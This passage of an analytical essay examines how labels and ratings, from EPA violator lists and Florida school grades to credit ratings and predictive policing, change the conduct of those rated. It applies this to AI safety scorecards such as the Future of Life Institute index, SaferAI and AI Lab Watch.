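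Across more than 100,000 plants from 2007 to 2013, high priority violators invested in pollution control in 17.5% of quarters, and ordinary violators in 4.9%. This comparison overstates the effect of high priority status, because plants with worse violations have more to fix. Of the high priority violators that had invested in the previous quarter, 49% returned to full compliance and another 26% became ordinary violators. Those that hadn't invested always kept the status, partly because Blundell and colleagues assumed, when building their data, that any plant that left the status had invested.

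To estimate what the system achieves, they modelled how each plant weighs the cost of investing against the fines and inspections it would otherwise face. They then simulated a regulator that ignores a plant's history. If it collected the same total in fines, damage from pollution would rise by 164%. To keep the damage at its current level, it would have to collect 519% more in fines. These modelled results combine the effects of designation with those of the fines and inspections that follow it. But they show why a regulator might want a bad label that it can remove. The regulator can be lenient about a first offence because the plant knows the penalty for a second will be higher.

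### What an F brought Florida's schools

Since 1999 Florida has graded its public schools from A to F, mainly on their pupils' test scores. A low grade brought help, supervision and the threat of losing pupils. Teams of local and state leaders assessed schools with a D or an F and recommended improvements. F schools had priority for reading coaches, under a programme that cost $11 million in 2001–02. D and F schools also had to accept site visits and send the state regular progress reports. If a school got an F in two years out of four, its pupils could take a voucher to a private school or move to a better-graded public one. Florida's Supreme Court struck down the vouchers in January 2006.

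*Feeling the Florida Heat?* (Rouse, Hannaway and colleagues, 2007) uses a change in Florida's school grading formula. Schools knew that a new formula was coming in 2002, but the state announced the details only on 5 March, while pupils were sitting the tests. The researchers calculated the grade each elementary school would have had under the old formula. Of the schools that would have got a D, 15% got an F under the new one. The researchers compared pupils in F schools with pupils elsewhere, controlling for the school's old-formula grade, its exact points and the pupils' earlier scores.

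A year later, pupils in F schools scored 0.06 to 0.14 standard deviations higher in mathematics than they would have without the F, and 0.06 to 0.10 higher in reading. Gains of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to between the 52nd and 56th percentile. The effects were still there after three years.

The researchers also surveyed the principals of Florida's public schools before and after the change, and more than 70% replied each time. F schools gave more attention to weak pupils, spent more time on teaching, reorganised the school day and gave teachers more resources. Principals had less control than before. These changes accounted for at least 15% of the gain in reading and 38% of the gain in mathematics. The rest could come from effort that a survey can't detect, or from tricks that raise test scores without teaching pupils more.

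It is hard to tell whether the pressure or the help worked. D schools got much of the same help as F schools. In 2007–08, the main assistance programme covered 79 F schools and 220 D schools. Any advantage F schools have over similar D schools therefore probably comes mostly from the pressure, although F schools had first claim on the help.

The pressure was less severe than it sounds. Only 5% to 10% of newly eligible pupils used the vouchers. Rouse and colleagues cite Chiang (2007), who found no evidence that principals of F schools were more likely to lose their jobs. But principals faced much more paperwork, and in interviews they and their teachers described an F as a social stigma.

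Researchers disagree about whether stigma alone would have been enough to improve schools. *What triggers school improvement* (2023) cites two studies that found stigma had positive effects and two that found the opposite. In New York City, schools that got an F did considerably better the next year than they would have with a D, according to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. But the city had also threatened serious consequences for a second F, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of stigma either.

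Low grades could also lead homeowners to press their local school to improve, because school grades affect house prices (Figlio and Lucas 2004, cited by Rouse and colleagues). Private donors may make improvement harder. Figlio and Kenny found that donations to Florida schools fell after a low grade, so a school could gain a reading coach from the state while losing money from its supporters.

### Higher scores for the same work

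In the first year of Florida's grades, 70 schools got an F. The next year only four did, and the year after that none. Some of them had surely improved, but under the early rules a school could avoid an F by passing just one of reading, writing and mathematics. Failing schools made their biggest gains in writing, where scores are easier to raise quickly. When the state changed the formula in 2002, 60 schools got an F. This suggests that schools had learned how to avoid the grade, though it doesn't prove that the earlier improvement was fake, because the state raised its standards at the same time.

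In *Do Accountability and Voucher Threats Improve Low-Performing Schools?*, Figlio and Rouse studied the first-year gains, which the state had credited to the threat of vouchers. They found similar gains in the raw scores but concluded that other factors may explain much of them.

Schools can also change who takes the test. Several studies that Rouse and colleagues cite found that schools under pressure classified more weak pupils as disabled, which kept their scores out of the school's results, although Chakrabarti (2006) found no sign of this in Florida. Another study found that schools timed suspensions so that certain pupils would miss the tests, and another that teachers were more likely to cheat when the pressure was greater. The National Education Policy Center's review of the Rouse study also mentions teaching to the test and dropping subjects that don't count.

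Surgeons have a similar option. When New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart surgery, a surgeon could improve his figures by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. Suppose he treats 90 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and 10 who each have a 20% risk. His expected death rate is 2.9%. If he refuses the 10, it falls to 1%, even though he is no better at surgery. States adjust the figures for how ill the patients were, which removes much of the incentive. But a surgeon can see signs of frailty that the adjustment misses, so he can still gain by refusing some patients.

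Dranove and colleagues' *Is More Information Better?* (2003) used records of older Medicare patients from across the country to study what happened in these two states. It found that surgeons and hospitals did select healthier patients, and that patients ended up at hospitals better suited to them. On balance, costs went up and health got worse, especially for sicker patients. The published death rates could therefore have improved while more people with heart disease did badly, because a patient whom no surgeon will operate on doesn't appear in any surgeon's figures.

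### When scrutiny changes conduct

In the successful cases, fixing the problem was the easiest way to avoid or escape the label. A high priority violator had to resolve its violations to lose that status. OSHA's inspectors looked at the workplace itself, and employers didn't know where the cut-off was, so they couldn't aim to stay just below it. In 2002, Florida's schools knew that better teaching would raise their grade but didn't yet know which subject would keep them from getting an F. It seems to help if people know what good conduct is but not exactly how it is scored.

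An actor also has to be able to afford the improvement. Johnson cites Chatterji and Toffel (2010) as evidence that environmental ratings lead companies to improve. That study found that poorly rated companies later improved more than others, mainly in heavily regulated industries and where improvement was cheap. If an actor can't pay to improve, help may work better than a larger fine. The difference between strongly and weakly unionised areas suggests that pressure also has to come from someone the actor depends on.

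Scores tend to rise even without better performance when those being graded choose what gets counted, as surgeons do with patients and schools with pupils. The same can happen when graders are reluctant to give bad grades. Los Angeles restaurant inspectors seem to have rounded 88s up to 90, and state regulators wanted plants in their states off the EPA's list.

An F from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't bring an AI developer inspections or extra help, and the developer can raise its grade partly by writing better documents. The equivalent of the surgeons' behavior would be to run fewer tests for dangerous capabilities, because an alarming result would count against the developer and a missing one might not. A grader can reduce this incentive by giving credit for testing and publishing whatever the result, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) does for disclosure, though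 such a grade wouldn't show whether the results were good.

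## Legitimacy: whose grades are believed, and what a grade does to standing

A grade can change how people regard a company even when it brings no inspectors or money. Legitimacy is acceptance by an audience, so a company can have it with some audiences but not others. In 2026, for example, Anthropic kept its top safety grade but lost a Pentagon contract.

People can act on a rating without believing it. A dean who thinks a ranking of law schools is nonsense may still spend money on climbing it, because applicants and trustees take it seriously. So researchers have to look at what people do about a rating as well as ask what they think of it.

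Legitimacy can be measured by asking peers to score one another every year, as US News & World Report does with colleges. Other measures are counts of invitations to summits and hearings, public endorsements, or citations in official documents, such as the Millennium Challenge Corporation's citation of the Doing Business indicator in its selection guide. All these measures have flaws. Peers may answer from hearsay, and governments invite powerful companies to summits regardless of their opinion of those companies. Press coverage is even weaker evidence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists the New York Times, the Financial Times and Nature among the outlets that featured its December 2025 index. This coverage shows that journalists know about the index, but not that officials or engineers accept its grades.

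The best evidence on how a label affects an organisation's standing comes from American universities, where yearly surveys provide data for researchers. Applying this evidence to AI developers is an inference.

### Deans, presidents and the magazine

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed law-school administrators about the US News ranking for work published in 2007. Administrators told them that schools had moved money towards whatever the magazine counted, even when they doubted it was well spent. They repeatedly described schools spending more on marketing to the people who fill in the magazine's reputation survey, and giving more merit scholarships to improve the statistics of their incoming students. Interviews can't establish how much of this spending would have happened anyway, but a school has little reason to send brochures to professors at rival schools unless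 it thinks their opinion affects its rank.

Bastedo and Bowman (2009), in *The U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*, tested whether published ranks influence opinion as well as the reverse. They begin with Oberlin College, which came fifth among liberal arts colleges in 1983, when US News ranked colleges only on reputation. After the magazine began to include figures on students and resources in 1988, Oberlin dropped out of the top ten, and by the mid-1990s it was close to dropping out of the top 25. Its reputation among other colleges also fell towards its new rank, although the college itself had changed little.

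One college proves nothing, so they took the 25 top liberal arts colleges and the 25 top national universities of 1989 and followed them to 2006. In simplified form, their main model is

reputation in 2006 = a × rank in 1989 + b × reputation in 1989 + c × change in quality + error

Bastedo and Bowman tested whether a college's published U.S. News rank affects its later reputation, measured by the score that presidents and deans at other institutions give it. Their model accounts for earlier reputation and for change in quality, which is the average change in the college's position on graduation and retention, faculty resources, selectivity and financial resources. If the published rank merely repeated what presidents and deans already thought, its effect should be about zero once the model includes their earlier opinion. Bastedo and Bowman still found a significant effect. Early reputation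 did not have the same effect on later rank, which is striking because the reputation survey makes up a quarter of the magazine's score.

The study has two weaknesses. Rank and reputation were so closely related in 1989 (a correlation of 0.78 among the liberal arts colleges) that it is hard to separate their effects with only 25 colleges of each type. The model also controls for changes in quality after 1989, but not for faults in 1989 that other colleges hadn't yet noticed. If Oberlin was already weaker than its reputation, the magazine's new figures would have shown this first, and presidents might have reached the same view years later without reading the magazine.

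Robert Morse of US News defended the survey to Inside Higher Ed, saying that reputation scores are stable because colleges change slowly, and that the colleges with the best reputations also have the best figures on things like graduation and admissions. But the magazine builds its ranks partly from those same figures, so reputation would match the figures even if presidents and deans simply copied the ranks. In later work, Bastedo and Bowman reported strong evidence of anchoring, in which people's judgements of reputation stay close to a number they saw earlier.

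Bastedo and Bowman found in *College Rankings as an Interorganizational Dependency* that rankings significantly influenced administrators, faculty, alumni and students from other states, but largely did not affect foundations and industry, which also give universities money. The magazine that publishes the rankings writes for outsiders, but it most strongly influenced people inside higher education. If AI is similar, a safety grade would first affect a developer's standing among researchers and engineers at other developers, and businesses that buy its models might hardly notice.

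### How Doing Business ended

A rater needs legitimacy of its own and can lose it. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking had so much legitimacy that governments built reform committees around it. In August 2020 the Bank paused the ranking because of irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions, which affected China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan.

The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In September 2021 WilmerHale reported that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leaders, who were seeking China's support for an increase in the Bank's capital. The alterations moved China from 85th place to 78th. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time of the changes, disputed the findings about her role. The Bank ended Doing Business the same month.

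Readers couldn't check the scores themselves, so proof that the Bank had altered one gave them reason to doubt the others, even though the change was only seven places out of about 190 and the known irregularities affected only four countries. The ranking's success had also made it worth manipulating, and India's officials lobbied for better scores. The Bank was badly placed to resist such pressure because it relied for capital on some of the governments it ranked.

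### Meta at 21% or at 5%

Raters can also damage one another's credibility by disagreeing. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared the ESG scores that six raters gave to the same companies. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They traced most of the disagreement (56%) to how the raters measured the same topics, and the rest to which topics the raters covered (38%) and how much weight they gave each one (6%).

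The AI raters disagree most visibly about Meta. In SaferAI's study of safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, the one-man scorecard, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta 5%.

SaferAI and Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently mainly because they differ in scope. SaferAI graded the commitments in each company's framework. Meta's framework describes concrete scenarios in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe and includes detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which lose points under SaferAI's rules. AI Lab Watch tracks what companies do about safety more broadly, and there Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta, for example on planning.

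So the two scorecards hardly contradict each other. A one-point difference on a scale that depends on judgement is a tie, and a company can easily match a rival on paper while doing much less. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) material for July 2025 contains the same reversal. On an indicator sheet that uses SaferAI's criteria (Future of Life Institute, 2025), Meta scores 33% for identifying risks and Google DeepMind 17%. Google DeepMind did slightly better at classifying known risks, and both got zero for finding unknown ones, so Meta's lead must have come from the remaining part, modelling how a risk turns into harm. But in FLI's overall grades that month, Google DeepMind got a C- and Meta a D.

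The AI raters generally agree more than this example suggests. Only five companies appear in both SaferAI's study and FLI's index of July 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The two sets of scores for these companies have a correlation of about 0.9, well above the average for ESG raters. Both raters put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last of the five, and differ only on the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. However, five companies are too few to generalise from, and FLI takes indicators and evidence from SaferAI, which makes agreement more likely.

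### What the raters want

SaferAI discloses in footnotes that it helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 came third in the ratings because Stelling and colleagues gave it 38% for risk governance, where the median was 20%. Its scores on the other three dimensions were only one to three points above the median. Without the governance score, it would have come fifth.

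Lenient marking may explain G42's good score, and readers can check this against SaferAI's published reasoning. But G42 could have done well even under fair marking, because people who know what an examiner looks for will write a document that contains it. The score would then describe the document accurately but be less useful as a sign of how carefully the company behaves.

FLI's interest is political, since it campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, campaigns when he presents the index. Axios quotes him from the July release: "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff." Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, reports that Tegmark wants "an FDA for AI", under which companies would have to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it, as drug makers must in the United States. Low grades support that case. FLI doesn't set the grades, but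 it chose the reviewers who do, picked the indicators and compiled the evidence. It says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

If FLI's campaigning biased its grades, it would probably lower every company's grade more than it would change their order, since FLI's case for regulation is stronger if the whole industry does badly. But a few indicators could also affect the order. One now records whether each company has endorsed a statement, for which FLI gathered signatures in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. FLI reports that the chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai signed, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had only a few signatures from staff and none from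 their leaders. Another indicator records whether the company answered FLI's own survey.

These two indicators are among ten in one of the index's six domains. Reviewers choose their own weights, but if they had weighted the ten equally, moving from an F to an A on one indicator would raise the overall score by 4 ÷ 60, or about 0.07 points, and doing so on both would raise it by about 0.13. That is enough to reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, but far too little to explain Anthropic's lead of more than two points over Mistral. A critic could still fairly ask why agreeing with FLI's politics should count towards a safety grade. FLI answers that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint.

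### Replies and silence

NDTV reports that when the news agency AFP asked Mistral about its last place, the company said FLI's framework wasn't suited to how it develops models. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Tegmark replied that FLI had contacted Mistral "many, many times" and got no answer to its survey. He said he was very disappointed, especially since Europe had led on AI safety.

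Mistral's objection has some merit. One indicator covers whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a company that lets people download its models has much less control over this. But other indicators apply to any developer. A company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework, as Mistral promised at the Seoul summit, and adopt a policy to protect whistleblowers. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both got a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F.

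Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and xAI didn't answer the survey in 2026 either. The four companies that didn't respond rank lowest in the index. Not responding may have lowered their scores, because the survey asks for information that companies rarely publish, and 16 of its 35 questions are about whistleblowing. Companies with little to report are also likely to be less willing to respond. The index gives no way to separate these explanations, so a low rank is weaker evidence about a company's safeguards if the company didn't answer the survey.

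FLI treats participation as a sign that companies accept the index. Its press release for the previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called the five survey responses a win for transparency. Tegmark told Kulp that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously, and four of the five American companies, all except Meta, had answered. In July 2026 the count was still four, because Meta had started answering and xAI had stopped. Answering counts towards the grade, so a company may also reply just to avoid losing points. That would still show that it cares about its grade, but not that it thinks the grade is fair.

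### Chinese companies and Western criteria

A more general objection is that the AI indices reward the way American companies show they are careful, which is mostly by publishing voluntary policies. According to the Future of Life Institute, China's national rules require developers to register algorithms, assess security before release and label AI-generated content, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A company that complies with these rules may see little point in publishing its own policy. An index that scores published policies would then give it less credit than an American company whose voluntary policy is not enforced.

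The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has tried to correct for this. It gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain, covering binding laws, technical standards and drafts. The summary explains, for instance, that officially voluntary standards are close to compulsory in practice, because regulators use them to judge whether a company has obeyed the law. Reviewers decide how much weight to give the regulation, and they seem to have given it some. In the December 2025 edition, they commended several practices that Chinese law requires, and in 2026 FLI wrote that the Chinese companies' grades largely reflect their regulatory environment.

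The correction is only partial. FLI also tells all three Chinese companies to move beyond "passive deference to regulation", so a company that obeys strict laws but does nothing more can't expect a good grade. Only one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in China. One indicator is whether companies reported on their safety practices to a scheme run by the G7, which China doesn't belong to. The grading sheet notes China's non-membership beside the Chinese companies' names, but individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any reviewer still marked them down for not reporting.

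The objection is strongest for governance and information sharing, where grades depend mainly on public documents and voluntary pledges. It is weakest for risk assessment, where all three Chinese companies got an F. FLI reports that no binding Chinese rule or national standard explicitly addresses the most extreme risks of advanced AI, so the index isn't known to be overlooking any state-required tests for those risks. The companies may run such tests privately, but so may Western ones. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also ranked above xAI and Mistral, so Chinese companies don't automatically rank last, though the two Chinese companies might have done better under different criteria.

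Even a fair grade may matter less to these companies. FLI notes that Chinese developers follow draft rules early to keep their regulators' goodwill. If those regulators decide whether Alibaba Cloud can release a model, a D- from an American nonprofit probably does the company little harm at home. The grade could do more harm abroad, where the company needs the trust of customers who know less about Chinese law.

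### When an audience can choose its rater

When ratings disagree, each carries less weight because people can choose which one to cite. Sauder and Espeland compared law schools, where US News dominates, with business schools, which several publications rank. They argued that having several rankings reduces the power of each, partly because a business school that drops in one can advertise its place in another. Similarly, Meta could quote its 21% from SaferAI, while its critics quote its 5% from AI Lab Watch. A company that wants to improve also gets mixed guidance, because SaferAI's criteria reward firmer wording, which is usually easier to change than the actions AI Lab Watch gives credit for.

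But a rater can be influential even when other raters disagree with it. ESG raters disagree widely, yet the ESG funds that Berg, Heeb and Kölbel studied seemed to follow only MSCI. MSCI's ratings mattered because the funds had settled on the same rater. No AI safety rater is known to have that position with investors, business customers or regulators. If a large insurer or government buyer adopted one scorecard, that scorecard could become influential even if the others still gave different grades.

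Until then, the AI grades should carry most weight where they agree. xAI has an F from FLI, a below-median 16% from SaferAI, zero for planning from AI Lab Watch and a joint-lowest score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). An engineer who wants to avoid the least careful developers would find a reason to reject xAI in any of the four, but would need to read the criteria before choosing between Meta and Google DeepMind.

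## When a label makes itself true or corrects itself

A label can start a feedback loop that makes the labelled actor riskier or safer. Sociologists, economists and computer scientists have worked out how such loops behave, but they weren't writing about AI developers, so any implications for AI are inferred.

### A sound bank that failed

The sociologist Robert Merton explained the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with an invented bank. The bank is thriving in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors queue to withdraw their savings, which frightens others into doing the same. The bank fails because no bank can repay all its depositors at once.

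Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. Later events then hide the original mistake. If a rumour that a bank is failing causes it to close, whoever started the rumour can point to the closure as proof. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes a similar point mathematically. Its prediction rules shape the outcomes they predict, yet no feasible test can tell their predictions from what really happens. So a rater's good track record doesn't prove that its labels were right when it published them.

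Merton cared mainly about race. White trade unionists in America kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Some Black workers, shut out of the unions and many jobs, then had little choice but to take strikers' places. As evidence that exclusion was the cause, Merton says that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions had admitted Black workers. He gives no figures, and those unions may have differed in other ways. Still, observing what happens after a label goes away is a better test of its effect than continuing to observe the labelled group.

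He also mentions the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true. A forecast of heavy traffic can clear a road if enough drivers hear it and stay home.

### How people respond to being labelled

Howard Becker argued in *Outsiders* (1963) that deviance results from other people applying rules to someone, and isn't a quality of the act itself. Some people get the label without having broken a rule, and many rule-breakers escape it. Becker reports that boys from middle-class areas weren't taken as far through the legal process as boys from slums who had done the same thing. A list of offenders therefore partly records whom the police chose to pursue.

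The label can then change the person. Triplett and Upton (2015), in *Labeling Theory*, describe the three phases of Becker's "deviant career". Someone breaks a rule, the authorities catch and label him, and he ends up in a group of people with the same label, who supply him with motives and excuses. By then "criminal" has become what Becker called a master status, which matters more to others than anything else about him. Something similar could happen to an AI developer with a reputation for recklessness. If its cautious staff and customers leave, those who remain will put less pressure on it to be careful.

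Critics of labelling theory pointed out that not everyone with a label offends again, and that punishment often makes another offence less likely. They also complained that the theory assumed everyone responds in the same way. In the 1980s, the sociologist Bruce Link and his colleagues partly answered this with a modified theory that described three ways psychiatric patients respond to expected rejection: hiding the diagnosis, withdrawing from other people, and trying to change people's minds. A developer could likewise publish less, stop answering surveys or argue with its raters. xAI stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) survey after getting a D, though the grade may not have been the reason.

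A more basic objection is that labels often follow real differences. Teachers' expectations can affect how well pupils do, but according to Simply Psychology's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, modern studies find the effect small because most expectations are accurate. A teacher who expects poor marks from a pupil who got them last year will usually be right, without having caused the poor marks. Similarly, a developer that gets an F two years running may simply have had bad safeguards both times.

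This objection works well against Merton's version, in which the belief has to start out false, but less well against the possibility that an accurate label also causes the risk it describes.

### Two accurate ratings for one company

Manso (2011), in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, models a company whose interest payments go up when its credit rating goes down. The owners keep paying as long as the company's income is high enough to make it worth their while, and they choose the level of income at which they give up and default. The rating agency only wants to be accurate, so it bases the rating on the chance of default within a set period. A tougher rating policy then works like this:

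1. The agency requires a higher income for a good rating, so the company is more likely to have a bad one.
2. A bad rating means higher interest, which leaves less for the owners.
3. The owners therefore default at a higher level of income than before.
4. Default is now more likely at any given income, so the tougher policy is accurate.

The same reasoning works in reverse for a softer policy, so the same company can end up in either of two ways. If the agency is soft, the company pays low interest, its owners keep it going and the good ratings turn out to be correct. If the agency is tough, interest is high, the owners give up early and the bad ratings turn out to be correct.

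In Manso's numerical example, the company earns 1 a year on average in the long run. After tax, it pays 0.75 a year if it has the good rating and 1.3 if it has the bad one, which is more than it earns on average. Bankruptcy destroys 20% of the company's value. The expected losses from bankruptcy are about 10% of the company's value today with the tough agency and close to zero with the soft agency. Someone who checked only whether the ratings had predicted defaults would find both agencies completely accurate.

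A small shock, such as a slight rise in interest rates, can also make the better outcome impossible. The rating then drops several steps at once, or the company defaults immediately, even though its business has barely changed. Having more than one agency doesn't necessarily help. If a loan contract uses the lower of two ratings, an agency that turns tough raises the company's risk and makes its rival's softer ratings wrong, so only the tough outcome can last. If the contract uses the higher rating, only the soft outcome can last. Manso cites a check of 50 bank loans in which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average. A business that refused to buy from any AI developer with an F from any rater would be using the lowest rating.

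These results depend on the model's assumptions. If interest doesn't vary with the rating, there is no feedback, and a standard version in which income doesn't tend to return to an average has only one possible outcome. The model also assumes that the company can't improve its income. Manso concedes that if its owners could raise income through their investments, a tough agency might sometimes be better for everyone. He cites a model by Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits (2006) in which ratings push companies towards safer projects. Real companies do seem to correct themselves to some extent. Almeida and colleagues, who studied the sovereign ceiling, cite Kisgen (2009) for the finding that companies borrow less after a downgrade, which should make default less likely.

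In a laboratory experiment with this kind of feedback, *Credit ratings and investments* (Bayona, Peia and Vlahu) found that ratings affected investors mainly by changing their beliefs about what other investors would do, rather than their beliefs about the company. Good effects seemed likely to outweigh bad ones, because inflated ratings helped investors coordinate and led to better results. An AI developer that sells new shares privately could face the same effect. An investor who thinks the developer's F grade is nonsense may still decide not to invest if she expects others to take it seriously and leave the company short of money.

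### When predictions settle down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) covers the general case of predictions that change what they predict, such as traffic forecasts that change traffic. It examines what happens if the forecaster keeps updating the prediction rule with new data. A rule is "performatively stable" if it is the best rule for the data that its own use produces, so another update would not change it.

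Suppose a bank forecasts how many borrowers in a certain group will default, and charges more interest when its forecast is higher. If it forecasts 50%, 70% default. Each 10 points added to that forecast causes another 2.5% of the group to default. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic follows Perdomo and colleagues' simplest example. After seeing 70% default, the bank forecasts 70%, which raises the actual rate to 75%. It then forecasts 75%, and the actual rate rises to 76.25%. The forecast and the actual rate soon converge at about 76.7%.

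Here each update shrinks the remaining error to a quarter of its size. Perdomo and colleagues prove that updating always settles at a single stable rule if

ε < γ/β

where ε is how much the outcomes can shift when the rule changes by one unit. The other two quantities describe how the forecaster measures error. γ is how sharply the error curve bends around the best rule, and β is how quickly the slope of that curve can change when the rule or the data change. Each update multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this number is below 1. In plain terms, updating works if people don't react too strongly to the predictions.

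If outcomes react too strongly to predictions, the updates may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. A forecaster who predicts 1 sees 0, then predicts 0 and sees 1, and so on forever. Each prediction makes itself false, which Merton called a suicidal prophecy. The same cycle would occur if a bad grade always made a developer fix everything and the good grade that followed always made it careless.

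A stable prediction isn't necessarily a good one. The bank's forecast of 76.7% is accurate, but partly because the forecasts themselves caused some of the defaults. If the bank forecast 90% instead, the real rate would rise to 80%. The forecast would be 10 points too high, but the bank's average squared error would fall because the borrowers' behaviour would be easier to predict. A rater whose reputation depends only on prediction errors may therefore have a reason to exaggerate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which methods for finding stable rules end up at the rule with the largest error.

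One remedy for overreaction is to update more slowly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a version of retraining that prevents large jumps between rounds. An AI index could similarly limit how far a grade moves between editions, but it would then be slow to report a real improvement or collapse.

### A minimal model of the loop

The numbers in this model are illustrative and not estimates of anything. Take the gap in risk between a labelled actor and its peers, on whatever scale the rater uses, and suppose that in each round of labelling

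new gap = g × old gap, where g = p + f

Here p is the share of the gap that would last into the next round without a label, and f is the effect of the label through treatment. If f is positive, the treatment makes the actor riskier. If f is negative, the treatment makes it safer. After n rounds, the gap is the starting gap times gⁿ. With a starting gap of 10 and p = 0.6:

| Effect through treatment (f) | g | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
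|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label (0) | 0.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 16.1 |
| −0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

With f = 0.5, the gap grows every round and the label becomes more and more accurate. With f = −0.3, the label corrects the problem almost completely. With f = 0.2, the gap shrinks from 10 to 3.3, but without the label it would have shrunk to 0.8. This case is the easiest to misjudge because the shrinking gap makes the label seem harmless or even helpful. A labelled developer that is slowly improving might have improved faster without the label.

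The gap grows if g is above 1, which here means f is above 0.4. If f is below −0.6, g is negative and the labelled actor overshoots, becoming safer than its peers in one round and riskier in the next.

Suppose an actor is no riskier than its peers, but a false label reports a gap of 10. With f = 0.2, the label creates a real gap of 2 in the first round. If the rater then checks the real gap before each new round and corrects the label, the gap shrinks by a fifth each time. If the rater never checks and keeps reporting 10, the real gap climbs towards 10 × f ÷ (1 − p), which is 5. With f = 0.4, it would climb towards 10, making the label accurate.

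The model is too simple. A company can't get riskier at a constant rate forever, because it may run out of money or leave the market, and its grade can't fall below F. Removing a label also may not undo its effect, as with the countries that recovered only part of their lost inflows after leaving the grey list.

Earlier evidence suggests that f can be negative or positive. Florida schools graded F raised their test scores, which points to a negative f. Companies downgraded along with their country cut their investment, which could weaken them and so point to a positive f. Neither study gives a value for f, because neither measured how much of a gap in risk appeared in the next rating.

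### More faults in the record

In the examples so far, the risk itself changed. A feedback loop can also change only the recorded risk, because people find more faults where they look harder. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied this with a model of software that sends police to places where they have recorded crime before.

In the model, one officer covers two districts. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day the officer draws a ball, goes to the district that matches its colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, he or she adds another ball of that colour. Crime in the other district goes unrecorded that day.

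Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A fair split would send the officer to B about 52% of the time. But every crime found in B makes another visit to B more likely, and in the long run the officer goes only to B. If the districts have equal crime rates, the final split depends on luck and on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. The true crime rates never change in this model, so a growing difference in recorded crime doesn't mean B has become more dangerous.

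Crime reports from residents weaken the loop, since people can report crimes no matter where the officer is. If these reports match the true crime rates and make up half of the data, the officer goes to B 53.6% of the time under Ensign and colleagues' formula, instead of 52.4%. The error is small, but the assumption about reports is generous. In their simulation of PredPol, a real policing program, the loop seemed to persist even with many reports from residents.

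Their remedy is to give less weight to crimes found in places the police visit often. If the police go to a district on 90% of days, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there. In the simulations, this brought the patrols close to the right split. It may not work if officers notice crime more easily in some districts than in others.

The same thing could happen to AI developers. Suppose two developers' models have equally many faults, and outside testers find one fault for every ten hours of work. If they spend 100 hours on the developer with a good grade and 300 hours on the one with a bad grade, they will find 10 faults in the first developer's models and 30 in the second's. If the next index counts known faults, the badly graded developer will look three times as bad and attract still more testers.

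Dividing by the hours of testing fixes this example, since both developers have 0.1 faults per hour. But testers usually find the easiest faults first, so the rate falls as testing continues, and the more heavily tested developer would look safer than it is. That developer may also become safer, because it can repair the 30 faults it knows about. But if customers see only the number 30 and leave, the feedback loop that raised its recorded fault count could start to raise its actual risk too.

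### Lost revenue and closer scrutiny

Suppose a developer with $1 billion in revenue spends $50 million on safety, and a bad grade costs it $100 million in sales. If it cuts all spending by 10%, its safety budget falls by $5 million. If it cuts safety first to protect the teams building its next model, the safety budget could fall by far more. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that falls behind has a reason to test its models less before releasing them.

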